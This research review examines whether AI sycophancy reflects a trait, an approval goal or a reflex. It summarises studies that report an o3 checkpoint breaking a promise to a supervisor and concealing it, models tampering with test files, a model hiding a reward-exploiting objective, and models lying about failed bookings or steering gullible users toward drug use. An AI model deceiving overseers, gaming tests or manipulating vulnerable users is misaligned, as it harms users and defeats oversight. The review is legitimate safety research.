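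For a worked example, suppose the model chooses the act with more expected approval more often, but not always. Its log-odds of praising the plan are then

w × (expected approval of praise − expected approval of criticism)

With the earlier numbers, the difference in brackets is 0.3 under belief A and −0.5 under belief B. Let w be 2 without steering. The table compares a vector that raises w to 6 with one that raises the difference in brackets by 0.4, so that the model thinks the evaluator likes praise more than it previously thought. For contrast, the table also includes a model with a people-pleasing trait, for which steering multiplies the odds of praising the plan by four.

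| What the vector changes | Praise under A | Praise under B | Belief sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the people-pleasing trait | 50% → 80% | 50% → 80% | 0 → 0 |
| Weight on approval | 65% → 86% | 27% → 5% | 0.38 → 0.81 |
| Belief about the evaluator | 65% → 80% | 27% → 45% | 0.38 → 0.35 |

If adding the vector increases the weight on approval, it makes praise more common under belief A and less common under belief B, and subtracting it would do the opposite. With w reduced to 0, the model would praise half the time under both beliefs. A developer who subtracted the vector to reduce flattery would therefore get more praise for the bad plan, 50% instead of 27%, whenever the model expected the evaluator to want candour.

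The other two vectors raise praise under both beliefs. Each adds the same amount to the log-odds of praise under A as under B, so the effects of steering and belief are additive. This can be hard to see in percentages near 0% or 100%. For example, multiplying the odds by four raises a 50% rate of praise by 30 points but a 95% rate by less than 4, which could look like an interaction between steering and belief. If praise rises under one belief and falls under the other, there is an interaction on any scale.

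An additive result would be harder to interpret. The model's belief sensitivity might come from an approval goal while the vector acted on a separate people-pleasing trait, and this combination could produce the percentages in the last row of the table. Asking the model to predict the evaluator's marks would help to distinguish the two explanations. A vector that favours "yes" could also add the same amount under both beliefs, so each question would need two wordings, one where "yes" flatters the woman and one where "yes" warns her. Researchers should also record whether each reply mentions the delivery cost, because a warmer tone alone could affect a judge's score.

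Yang and colleagues ran the steering half of this design, with random directions and reversed options as controls, but didn't vary their models' beliefs about an evaluator. Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about graders through further training. Anthropic's experiment falls between the two because it weakened the model's representation of being graded without giving it a new belief about what graders like.

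Combining the halves creates a technical problem if researchers instil the beliefs by training, because each belief then requires its own copy of the model, and the same vector may act more strongly in one copy than in another. They could check this by steering a third copy trained for the same amount on unrelated material. They could also let the model edit the budget. If a vector made the model more likely to hide the delivery cost, but only when the model expected the evaluator to miss the edit, the effect would be hard to explain as a change in warmth or in a habit of saying yes.

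## Changing what a model believes its grader wants

To find out whether a model seeks its grader's approval, researchers have to change what it believes the grader likes without changing anything else. The obvious way is to state the belief in the prompt. With the meal-subscription plan, they could run the model once with a line stating that the grader rewards praise and once with a line stating that it rewards criticism, then compare the replies.

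In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues published a test that instills the belief through further training instead. They had also tried prompts, and their results help explain why they preferred training.

### A preference stated in the prompt

A prompt can expose reward-seeking. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. A late-training version of o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, reasoned that it should please the grader and returned 4.

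*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a more systematic test. The researchers told models that the grader rewarded one coding style and that another party, such as the user, wanted the opposite. When they also ordered a model to satisfy one party above all others, its code followed that party's stated preference, which showed that the test could detect a known preference. Without such an order, models often ignored the stated preferences unless another instruction told them to think about them.

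Small changes to the prompt also altered the results. When the statement appeared in the user's message, GPT-5.5 sided with the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. After the researchers added one line that looked like a test's internal label, the figures fell to −9 and −5, a slight preference against the grader.

The model may have recognised the conflict as a test. In another case, a late o3 checkpoint worked out that the grader's preferred style would earn the marks, then considered whether the exercise was testing if it would put OpenAI first even if that lowered its grade. It wrote the code in OpenAI's preferred style. The result counts as evidence against reward-seeking, though the model may still have been seeking the approval of whoever set the test.

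Another of the researchers' complaints about prompts is less convincing. They expected reward-seeking to grow during o3's training, but the prompt experiments didn't show it. In several set-ups, the early checkpoint followed the grader more than the late one did. They attribute this to the method, because the late checkpoint reasons more about tests and follows instructions in prompts less reliably. That may be right, but the same results could also be read as evidence that reward-seeking didn't grow. The researchers concede that these signals do little to separate the two readings.

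### Documents from a false world

The alternative is synthetic document fine-tuning, which teaches a model a false fact by training it on invented documents that take the fact for granted. It has four steps:

1. Researchers write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true. For example, OpenAI's grader might give higher scores to code with single quotation marks.
2. A language model breaks the description into separate facts.
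3. The same language model expands the facts into a large collection of news articles, internal memos, academic papers and other documents.
4. The researchers train the model under test to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining.

Each imaginary world had about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens. One document, a training video script, claimed that programs written in a certain style passed 96% of the grader's quality checks. In another, a staff meeting transcript, a speaker quoted OpenAI's chief executive on the moral importance of double quotation marks.

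The documents describe what the grader likes but never show an AI model responding to the grader. If they had shown models obeying it, the model under test could have copied them, and the experiment would have measured imitation.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had found in *Believe it or not* that facts planted this way behave much like ordinary knowledge. Models apply them to indirectly related tasks and maintain them under hostile questioning. However, in early experiments, models could state the grader's preference when asked but often failed to use it while writing code. The researchers changed the method to make the facts more prominent, though recall remained low in some tasks.

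### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Planting a belief about what one party wants was not enough to show whom a model was trying to please. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that favoured list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. The model concluded that the leadership would want OpenAI's code to comply with EU law, so it wrote list comprehensions. Similar reasoning could make a model that only wanted to help users look like a reward-seeker.

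The solution was to set the grader against an opposing authority. There were three of these:

- the worldwide community of developers who use AI coding tools, representing the user
- OpenAI's leadership, representing the developer
- the fictional EU law, which a coding model should have little reason to care about

The researchers then train two copies of the same model. One copy learns that the grader prefers some feature f, such as list comprehensions, and that the opposing authority prefers its opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the researchers count how often f appears:

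grader gap = rate of f (grader wants f, opponent wants the opposite) − rate of f (grader wants the opposite, opponent wants f)

Suppose the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30% (invented numbers). The grader gap is then 50 points. A model that always followed its own taste would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with the opponent would have a negative gap. The grader gap is a form of belief sensitivity, but measuring it also involves changing what the model believes about a rival.

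The main results use log-odds instead of percentages. In log-odds, the gap in this example is 1.39 − (−0.85), or about 2.2.

The gap is relative, so a gap of zero could mean that the model cares about neither party or that it cares equally about both. The gap also won't show whether the model cares most about an authority that the documents never mention.

### Coding style during o3's training

The researchers applied the test to four checkpoints from a training run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the o3 that the public used. The test covered three style choices: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors gracefully or stops immediately. None of these choices makes the code more correct, so a model has little reason to change style except to satisfy someone.

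The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Each copy wrote code in 14 sets of tasks. Ten sets placed the coding inside a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a script that would shut the model down, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

The average gap in favour of the grader rose between the earliest and latest checkpoints against all three opponents. The researchers estimated a practically 100% probability of a real increase in each case. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap changed much less, although it probably rose a little for users against EU law (98%). If the model had simply become more obedient to whatever it read, these gaps should have changed about as much as those involving the grader.

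The increase was clear for short Python exercises but much less certain for a set of longer programming exercises, where the probability of an increase ranged from 60% to 81%. In coding tasks built around an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

The most serious rival explanation is that late checkpoints recalled the planted facts more often. They mentioned these facts more often in their written reasoning. Among the longest fifth of the reasoning texts in the ten added tasks, about 1% mentioned them at the earliest checkpoint and 11% at the latest. If a model recalls a fact more often, the fact will affect its behaviour more often, even if its motives haven't changed.

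To check this, the researchers looked only at replies whose reasoning recalled an authority's preference correctly. The increase remained, with a probability of at least 99.7% against each opponent. But in each of the added tasks, they had to discard about 99% or more of the earliest checkpoint's replies, and only seven or eight of the 14 task sets had enough replies left to compare. Memory is therefore a less likely explanation, but the check doesn't rule it out.

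The models' reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's. This could mean that the models care more about the grader, or that graders are more natural to think about while coding. Python's official style guide might be a fairer comparison because it is also closely associated with code. The researchers suggest this comparison but haven't run it.

### Promises and false reports

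Next, the researchers used documents about honesty. In these, a rule prevents an AI agent from finishing a task, and the agent can either secretly break the rule or admit failure. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse.

In the test, called Broken Promises Coding, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a programming task. To get permission to use the tool, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use it. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model made the promise and then broke it, based on about 300 runs for each figure.

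| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion changed little. Most of the gap comes from the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty. That copy usually kept its promise even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. Its good behaviour depended on its belief about the grader, which could easily change.

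In one late-checkpoint transcript, which the researchers describe as cherry-picked, the model recalled that OpenAI's leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests on the code, and that an honest refusal would fail them. It made the promise, broke it by editing the file, and didn't tell the user.

The result was similar in a second test, in which the model suffers bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. Which of the two beliefs the model held made a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint. But both tests resemble the situations in the documents, so they don't show how far the effect extends to other situations.

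### Checking the test on models with known loyalties

Because nobody knows what o3 is aiming for, the researchers also ran the test on models they had trained to please a particular party. They instructed gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to serve the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership in tasks where the three wanted different things. They kept the attempts that served the chosen party and had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own goal. Fine-tuning on these examples produced three models, each sycophantic towards a different one of the three parties.

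On short Python exercises, the test identified the right authority every time. The grader-pleasing model, for instance, favoured the grader over users by 81 points. The user-pleasing model did less well and sided slightly with the grader against users in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the model, because gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader before fine-tuning and the user-pleasing version had absorbed its training least firmly. Fine-tuning moved the gap between grader and users towards users in all four sets, which supports their explanation and suggests that a change in the gap is more reliable than its size at any one time.

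A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained. Redwood rewarded the models for passing tests on programming tasks, regardless of how they passed, and both learned to alter the test files. The table shows the average grader gap for list comprehensions, in percentage points, across the three opponents.

| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
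| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

Redwood separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly than Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi's smaller gap matches that impression, which is mild evidence that the gap measures something real. The gap might also be smaller because the documents are all about OpenAI, and a model from another company has less reason to treat OpenAI's grader as its own.

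Most of the figures come from one fine-tuned copy per condition. When the researchers trained a smaller model five times on different samples of the same documents, the rate of list comprehensions ranged from 82% to 86%. The samples overlapped by more than four fifths, so the true variation is probably larger, but it would have to be much larger to explain a change from 33% to 86%.

### Deference and the use of any means

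A large grader gap is hard to explain by a learned reflex or a people-pleasing trait. The documents gave the models no reward for changing their code, and a fixed habit should have continued whatever the documents contained. Both copies received the same user messages, so a disposition to respond to social cues doesn't explain why they behaved differently. The remaining explanation is some form of deference to the grader.

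The study does not establish the reason for this deference. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. As long as the grader has power over the model, both motives lead it to write the same code. Documents describing a grader whose scores no longer affect anything might separate the two motives. Related motives that Redwood Research describes, such as seeking influence after release, could also produce a large gap.

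The gap also doesn't show what a model would do to win approval. The three loyal models had large gaps after learning deference by imitation, and the researchers suspect that this training gave them surface patterns rather than deep preferences. A clerk who types every letter in her manager's favourite font is deferring to him, but that doesn't show she would forge a signature for him. Choosing single quotation marks to suit a grader is similar, because it has no downside for anyone.

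The broken promises are more serious because the late checkpoint deceived a supervisor, but the documents had described secretly breaking a rule as the kind of act the grader rewards. A model with a full approval goal would also do things that neither its training nor the documents had suggested. The reward hackers come somewhat closer to having such a goal. Training them to tamper with tests made them more responsive to a grader's opinion of list comprehensions, which are unrelated to the tampering. They had acquired a wider concern with the grader, though the experiment didn't test whether they would find new ways to please it.

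Most of this evidence comes from short programming tasks. The researchers treat reward-seeking as something a model can do in one kind of task and not in another, so a model that writes code to satisfy its grader might still praise a business plan out of warmth. The summary in Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* states more broadly that production reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking, but the evidence for this comes from one training run in one family of models, which the researchers list as a limitation.

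### Doubts about the documents

Among the readers who raised objections to the study online, one expected the checkpoints to put OpenAI's wishes above the grader's if they had received safety training, and thought it odd that OpenAI's leadership would have a strong policy on quotation marks. Safety training may well matter, but the same reader pointed out that the released gpt-oss-120b, which has had safety training, also leaned towards the grader.

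The oddity of the documents could also matter if later checkpoints found it more believable that graders care about style than that executives do, because the gap would then grow without any change in motive. The researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate the documents' realism on a 20-point scale. The late checkpoint's ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, and the drop was similar for every authority. The researchers consider this weak evidence, since a model's stated opinion of a document may not reflect how deeply it absorbs the contents.

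Another reader wondered whether the method works only because no developer has yet trained models to be suspicious of planted facts. One of the researchers agreed that it might fail on more capable models, and thought that even current models could learn to detect false facts. The researchers searched about 80,000 replies and found one in which a model considered whether the planted information was a red herring. But a model could have doubts without writing them down, and a suspicious model could behave well while it thought it was being tested.

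The same researcher, when asked, said the method could measure sycophancy, though the team hadn't explored this. For the meal-subscription plan, one copy of an assistant could learn that graders reward praise and users want candour, while another learned that graders reward candour and users want praise. Both copies would then read the same message from the woman. If the first copy praised the plan much more often, its praise could not come only from a wish to please her, because it would believe she wanted candour.

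### A model taught to exploit its reward model

Anthropic had already used synthetic documents to create something like an approval goal on purpose. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues first taught a model that reward models give high scores to certain features that don't make a reply better. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

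Suppose the documents had described two biases, one towards replies that quote a proverb and one towards replies that end with a joke, and that training had rewarded only the proverbs. A model with a learned reflex would add proverbs to its replies. If a model also began to add jokes, they would be hard to explain as a reflex, because the only thing proverbs and jokes have in common here is that a reward model overrates both. The jokes would not be a response to the user either, whose question might have nothing to do with humour.

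The experiment therefore shows that a language model can acquire a motive that extends to acts training never rewarded, which is the main way an approval goal differs from a habit. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a motive, because the researchers chose both the documents and the rewards to create it. The model also learned about the biases from the documents, so it didn't have to discover a new way to win approval.

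The most useful difference between the experiments for understanding ordinary models is the order of training. The o3 checkpoints received reinforcement learning before the planted beliefs, so the documents could reveal an existing deference to graders but could not have caused it. Anthropic's model learned what reward models like before it was rewarded for acting on that knowledge. Commercial models are trained in the same order as Anthropic's model, and Turner's critics rely on this in their reply to him. In Anthropic's experiment, knowledge about rewards did come to guide the model's behavior.

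## What each account predicts about manipulation

The belief experiments mostly measured harmless acts, such as a choice of quotation marks. The cause of a model's agreeableness matters more when the model influences the person who judges it. Manipulation here means influencing an evaluator's judgement by means other than good reasons. Suppose the woman with the meal-subscription plan is about to rate the model's reply. An accurate calculation of her delivery costs would give her a good reason to rate it highly. A compliment on her courage, an invented survey of commuters or a spreadsheet too tangled to check might earn the same rating without giving her one.

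The definition doesn't require intention, so a model can manipulate out of habit. It also excludes altering the recorded rating, which is tampering with the reward.

### Whom a model would influence, and when

A people-pleasing trait responds to a social cue, so it should produce much the same flattery and agreement for everyone who gives that cue. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding that models validate either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective the prompt presents. The trait account predicts this, but so does the account in which the model's goal is each user's approval.

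The flattery of the withdrawn GPT-4o update fits people-pleasing as a trait better than approval as a goal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an exchange in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied that this was incredibly powerful. Flattery this crude is hard to explain as an attempt to win approval over the model's whole deployment, though it could be an attempt to get a high rating on the next reply.

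We would expect a model with approval as a goal to tailor its influence to each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that knows a user's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could pick the arguments and appeals most likely to work on that user. The paper describes this as a risk but doesn't measure it. We would also expect the model to manipulate only when doing so would increase approval.

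| User | Mark for encouragement | Mark for a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Easily swayed | 9 | 5 |
| Careful | 3 | 9 |

If p is the probability that the user is easily swayed, encouragement gains 4 marks with probability p and loses 6 with probability 1 − p. It has the higher expected mark when

4p > 6(1 − p), or p > 0.6

If half of all users were easily swayed, the probability p that a stranger is easily swayed would be 0.5, and the model would warn her. If she then said that she always trusts computers, and this raised p to 0.8, the model would encourage her instead. The same calculation gives the model a reason to conceal manipulation. If careful users gave a zero rating to encouragement they saw through, the threshold for encouraging someone would rise to about 0.69, so the model would manipulate fewer people or look for a trick that is harder to spot.

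If the manipulation were a learned reflex, the model would encourage both kinds of user and would continue after one of them objected.

Training can blur this contrast. If training rewards encouragement whenever a note describes the user as gullible, the model can learn to give it reflexively when it sees such a note. It will then treat the two kinds of user just as a model with an approval goal would. Selective manipulation is therefore evidence against a uniform trait, but it doesn't show whether the model chose its targets during the conversation or training had fixed them. To find out, researchers would have to measure belief sensitivity by changing only what the model believes its targets approve of.

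### Users who could be swayed

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained open model, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. The simulated users rated each reply from 1 to 10. The best sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on both groups, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

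In one setting, the model had to book a flight or a table with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, it acted as a therapist to people tempted by gambling, drugs or theft, and learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training when all the users' feedback rewarded such behaviour.

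The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible. Notes on each user described the sensible ones as independent and the easily swayed ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were easily swayed, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly. In a check on a model trained with a mixture of users, someone who had never tried methamphetamine asked whether to use it. The model advised strongly against it, but recommended the drug when the researchers added two lines saying that the user depended on the chatbot and took its word as absolute truth. General tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no clear difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% swayable users.

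A uniform people-pleasing trait can't explain why the model targeted gullible users, since both kinds of user came with similar troubles. An approval goal could explain it, but so could a trigger. The researchers tried replacing the notes about gullibility with a favourite colour, so that users who liked red rewarded encouragement to drink and users who liked blue didn't. The model learned to target the red-lovers, and faster than it had learned to target the gullible. It couldn't have learned from reading about people that red-lovers want this encouragement, so the connection must have come from the ratings. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. Still, a model with an approval goal could have learned the connection as a fact about red-lovers and then used it to get approval.

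In another variant, easily swayed users and other users opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart by what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily swayed users and 20% of conversations with the others. The model was at least responding to differences between users during the conversation, but it may have been doing so by a fixed rule. Williams and colleagues expect both percentages to depend on the proportion of easily swayed users in training, which was half in this experiment.

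Researchers could test this by using planted documents, like those of Højmark and colleagues, to lead the finished model to believe that nearly all users now mark encouragement down. A model with an approval goal should then need stronger signs of gullibility before it encouraged anyone, whereas under a fixed rule the 75% and 20% figures would stay roughly the same. For the colour experiment, the documents could report that red-lovers had come to resent encouragement.

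The model's written reasoning gives some support to the fixed rule. Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with 10% swayable users to reason in a private scratchpad before it replied. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme case where the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill this user, only one of 20 replies advised against it. In a rare transcript, the model instead gave its aim as keeping control over the user. Mostly this looks like a trained behaviour that the model makes excuses for. But the reasoning may not reflect what produced the replies, and the researchers are cautious about inferring motives from it.

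A model trained only on users who were unsure whether to try something risky consistently lied about bookings when it was placed in the booking setting. This is evidence that it had learned something broader than a single trick, since a stock phrase wouldn't have carried over, but a general tendency to tell users what they want to hear might have.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent manipulation by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying and learned to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The model may have been hiding from the filter, as the goal account predicts, or the filter may have produced the change by itself, since it deleted the obvious lies and left the subtle nudges to earn reward. Anthropic trained another model to exploit the biases of reward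 models and to hide that objective, and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it for other researchers in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. This model shows that a network can learn to hide an objective, but not that ordinary feedback would teach it to.

All of the users were simulated, and conversations had at most two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm. The researchers argue that their result would hold even if only a small minority of real users gave feedback like this, which is plausible, but they didn't measure how many do.

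### Wrong answers that convince

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a study with real evaluators. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People judged the models' outputs from before and after RLHF training. The 35 evaluators of answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

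The question-answering task had two versions with different reward models. One was trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study tended to write only a few simple tests. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

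| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. Their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and cited invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative. Their wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' errors, since the students checking the programs spent slightly longer on those written after training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after ordinary training.

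This is manipulation under the definition, but a people-pleasing trait explains it poorly, because the evaluators had expressed no opinion for the model to agree with and no feelings for it to soothe. Deciding between a goal and a reflex is harder, partly because of doubts about the experiment.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the study and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll had co-led the work on simulated users. But they object that the question-answering set-up left the model little to learn except how to mislead. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good. The model in training saw a passage cut so short that in about 87% of cases it couldn't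 have worked out the answer.

When the critics reran the version with the general reward, their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. They then supplied the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they restored the shortened passages and kept the other changes, the model learned little but didn't become less accurate.

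The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, since the human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage. They reply that those judges had other help and that the paper doesn't mention the restriction. The team reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were missing their endings, and that a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code.

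The original measurements are still useful evidence, since the evaluators did accept more wrong answers. They are best read as showing what happens when neither the model nor its grader can find the truth. A model that always picks A and defends it fluently responds the same way to every question, which looks much more like a reflex than a plan fitted to the reader. To check, researchers could tell the trained model that its next evaluator has the answer key and unlimited time. A model with an approval goal that expects honesty to score better than a confident guess should admit that the passage is too short to settle the question, while a model acting on reflex would produce another fluent defence.

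Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar effect with automated judges. Small Qwen3 models answered school maths problems, judged their own answers without an answer key, and trained on those verdicts. Zhou had them answer in a format that suppressed written reasoning, which kept accuracy low. In the main experiment, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge did not become more lenient.

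The gap between acceptance and accuracy has a simple ceiling:

gap = (share wrong × share of wrong answers accepted) − (share right × share of right answers rejected)

The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, about 80% here. When the same model reasoned step by step, it was already right about 84% of the time, and the gap was only 9 points. Manipulation was common where honest success was rare, as the goal account predicts, but the limit on the gap guarantees much of this pattern whatever the model's motives.

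The errors also convinced judges that weren't used in training. A Llama model went from accepting 48% of wrong answers to 57%, and a Gemma model from 76% to 92%. Training had found mistakes that look right to language models in general. Some of the problem also comes from how the evaluators judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that when weak judges hear only one side's argument, they err mostly by endorsing wrong answers. In Zhou's experiment, a judge that had to commit to its own answer first accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, while a judge that was told to recompute the answer but could copy the one in front of it accepted 71.9%.

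A good test of motive would be to lead a trained model to expect either a judge that only reads its answers or one that solves the problem first. If the model had an approval goal and could choose how carefully to work, it should polish its answers for the first judge and check its sums for the second. Zhou's experiment used small models and one main task, and gave the model no way of knowing who would judge it.

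### When somebody else loses

Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, tested whether models still favour the user when that means another person loses. In each prompt, the user and a friend had bet on a factual question. One gave the right answer and the other a common misconception, and the model had to reply "You" or "Friend" to say who had won. The user was right half the time, so an unbiased model would award the user 50% of the bets. Each side also spoke first equally often. Four models, all now superseded, each judged 100 questions in four wordings, with 50 repeats of each.

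| Model | Bets awarded to the user | Wrongly ruled against the user | Wrongly ruled against the friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43% | 17% | 3% |
| Mistral Large | 45% | 15% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 15% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56% | 6% | 18% |

The last two columns count only bets that the user or the friend, respectively, should have won. GPT-4o and Gemini favoured the user, and Claude and Mistral favoured the friend. All four also leaned towards whoever spoke last. Gemini, for example, gave a correct user the win 99% of the time when the user's claim came second and 89% when it came first.

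The preference for the friend disappeared when nobody stood to lose. In those prompts, either the user or the friend had answered a question, and the user asked "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?" All four models were more likely to say yes when the answer was the user's, although for one the difference was within the margin of error. Ben Natan and Tsur call the earlier pattern "moral remorse" but do not claim that the models have intentions. They speculate that raters' ideas of fairness taught some models to overcompensate.

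GPT-4o and Gemini behaved as a simple people-pleasing trait predicts, favouring the person in the conversation in both set-ups. Claude and Mistral fit only if the trait also includes courtesy towards people who aren't present.

Claude wrongly ruled against the user in about one in six of the bets that the user should have won, and an approval goal doesn't easily explain these errors. Pleasing the friend would have gained the model nothing, because he couldn't rate the answer. An approval-seeking model might avoid favouring the user if evaluators disliked favouritism, but naming the right winner would satisfy those evaluators. Leaning towards the friend makes more sense as a strategy when the model is unsure of the answer. Claude was probably unsure of some, since it answered 87.5% of the questions correctly when Ben Natan and Tsur asked them directly. A learned reflex against siding with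 the speaker in a dispute would explain the errors more easily, but that explanation was proposed after the result was known.

The experiment measured finished models, so it can't show whether the switch came from a judgement about the loser or from a habit triggered by the word "bet". Varying the stakes would help, because concern for the friend should grow if he stood to lose a month's rent instead of a coffee, while a habit should have the same effect in both cases. To test whether approval is a goal, researchers could plant the belief that fact-checkers will rate the verdict, or that the friend will. A model that seeks its rater's approval should become more accurate in the first case and favour the friend even more in the second.

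The number of questions matters more than the number of prompts in any such test. Ben Natan and Tsur ran the models at a temperature of zero, which makes a model give nearly the same reply each time, so the 50 repeats added little independent evidence. In their significance tests, they treated all 20,000 replies from each model as independent, which makes the smaller differences look more certain than 100 questions can justify.

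## How each account generalizes to new situations

Training doesn't cover every situation a model will meet. Its behaviour in new situations depends on what it learned in training, whether that was a disposition, a goal or a habit, and researchers call this carrying-over generalization. For example, the bets between a user and a friend probably resembled little in the models' feedback training, and two of the four models stopped favouring the user in them. The three accounts predict different behaviour when the model's relationship with the user changes, when a new way to get reward becomes available, when nobody is scoring its answers, and when somebody openly gives the model control of its own reward.

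### Longer acquaintance and different roles

Suppose the woman with the meal-subscription plan has talked to the same assistant every day for two weeks. If the assistant has a people-pleasing trait, it should flatter her more, whatever they have been talking about, because familiarity gives it more social cues to respond to. If it has an approval goal, it should use what it has learned about her, and might praise her less if she has shown that she respects critics. If its flattery is a learned reflex, the two weeks of conversation should hardly change it.

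*Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how a long conversation with a user affects a model's advice. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges sent their ordinary queries to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini, each in one unbroken conversation that averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both since superseded, for advice on ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each model answered with and without a student's conversation in its context, and an automated judge identified replies that found no fault with the person asking. With the conversation, the share of such replies rose from 59% to 71% for Claude and from 89% to 91% for GPT-4.1 Mini.

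As the trait account predicts, the rise didn't depend on what the student had discussed. A second measure doesn't favour either account. Students rated how closely the models' political explanations reflected their own views, and the match improved only where a model could infer those views accurately. This fits a goal of approval, but it also fits a trait, because even an agreeable person has to know an opinion before sharing it.

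Claude's larger rise may have another cause. The conversations it read contained two weeks of replies by GPT-4.1 Mini, the more sycophantic of the two models, and Claude may have continued in the same manner. Having Claude hold its own conversations with the students would have removed this possibility.

Giving a model facts about a user had a different effect from having it talk with her. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models short profiles of invented users, with randomly chosen ages, jobs and personality traits. A judge compared each model's replies with and without the profile, rating emotional warmth and hedging separately from whether the model accepted the user's framing or gave up its own position.

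Profiles generally made the replies warmer and more deferential in tone. Their effect on substance depended on the model's role:

| Situation | Warmth and deference | Independence of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Rose | Rose: models challenged the user's framing more |
| Judging the user's conduct | Rose | No clear change |
| Debating the user | Rose | Fell: models were more open to the user's position |

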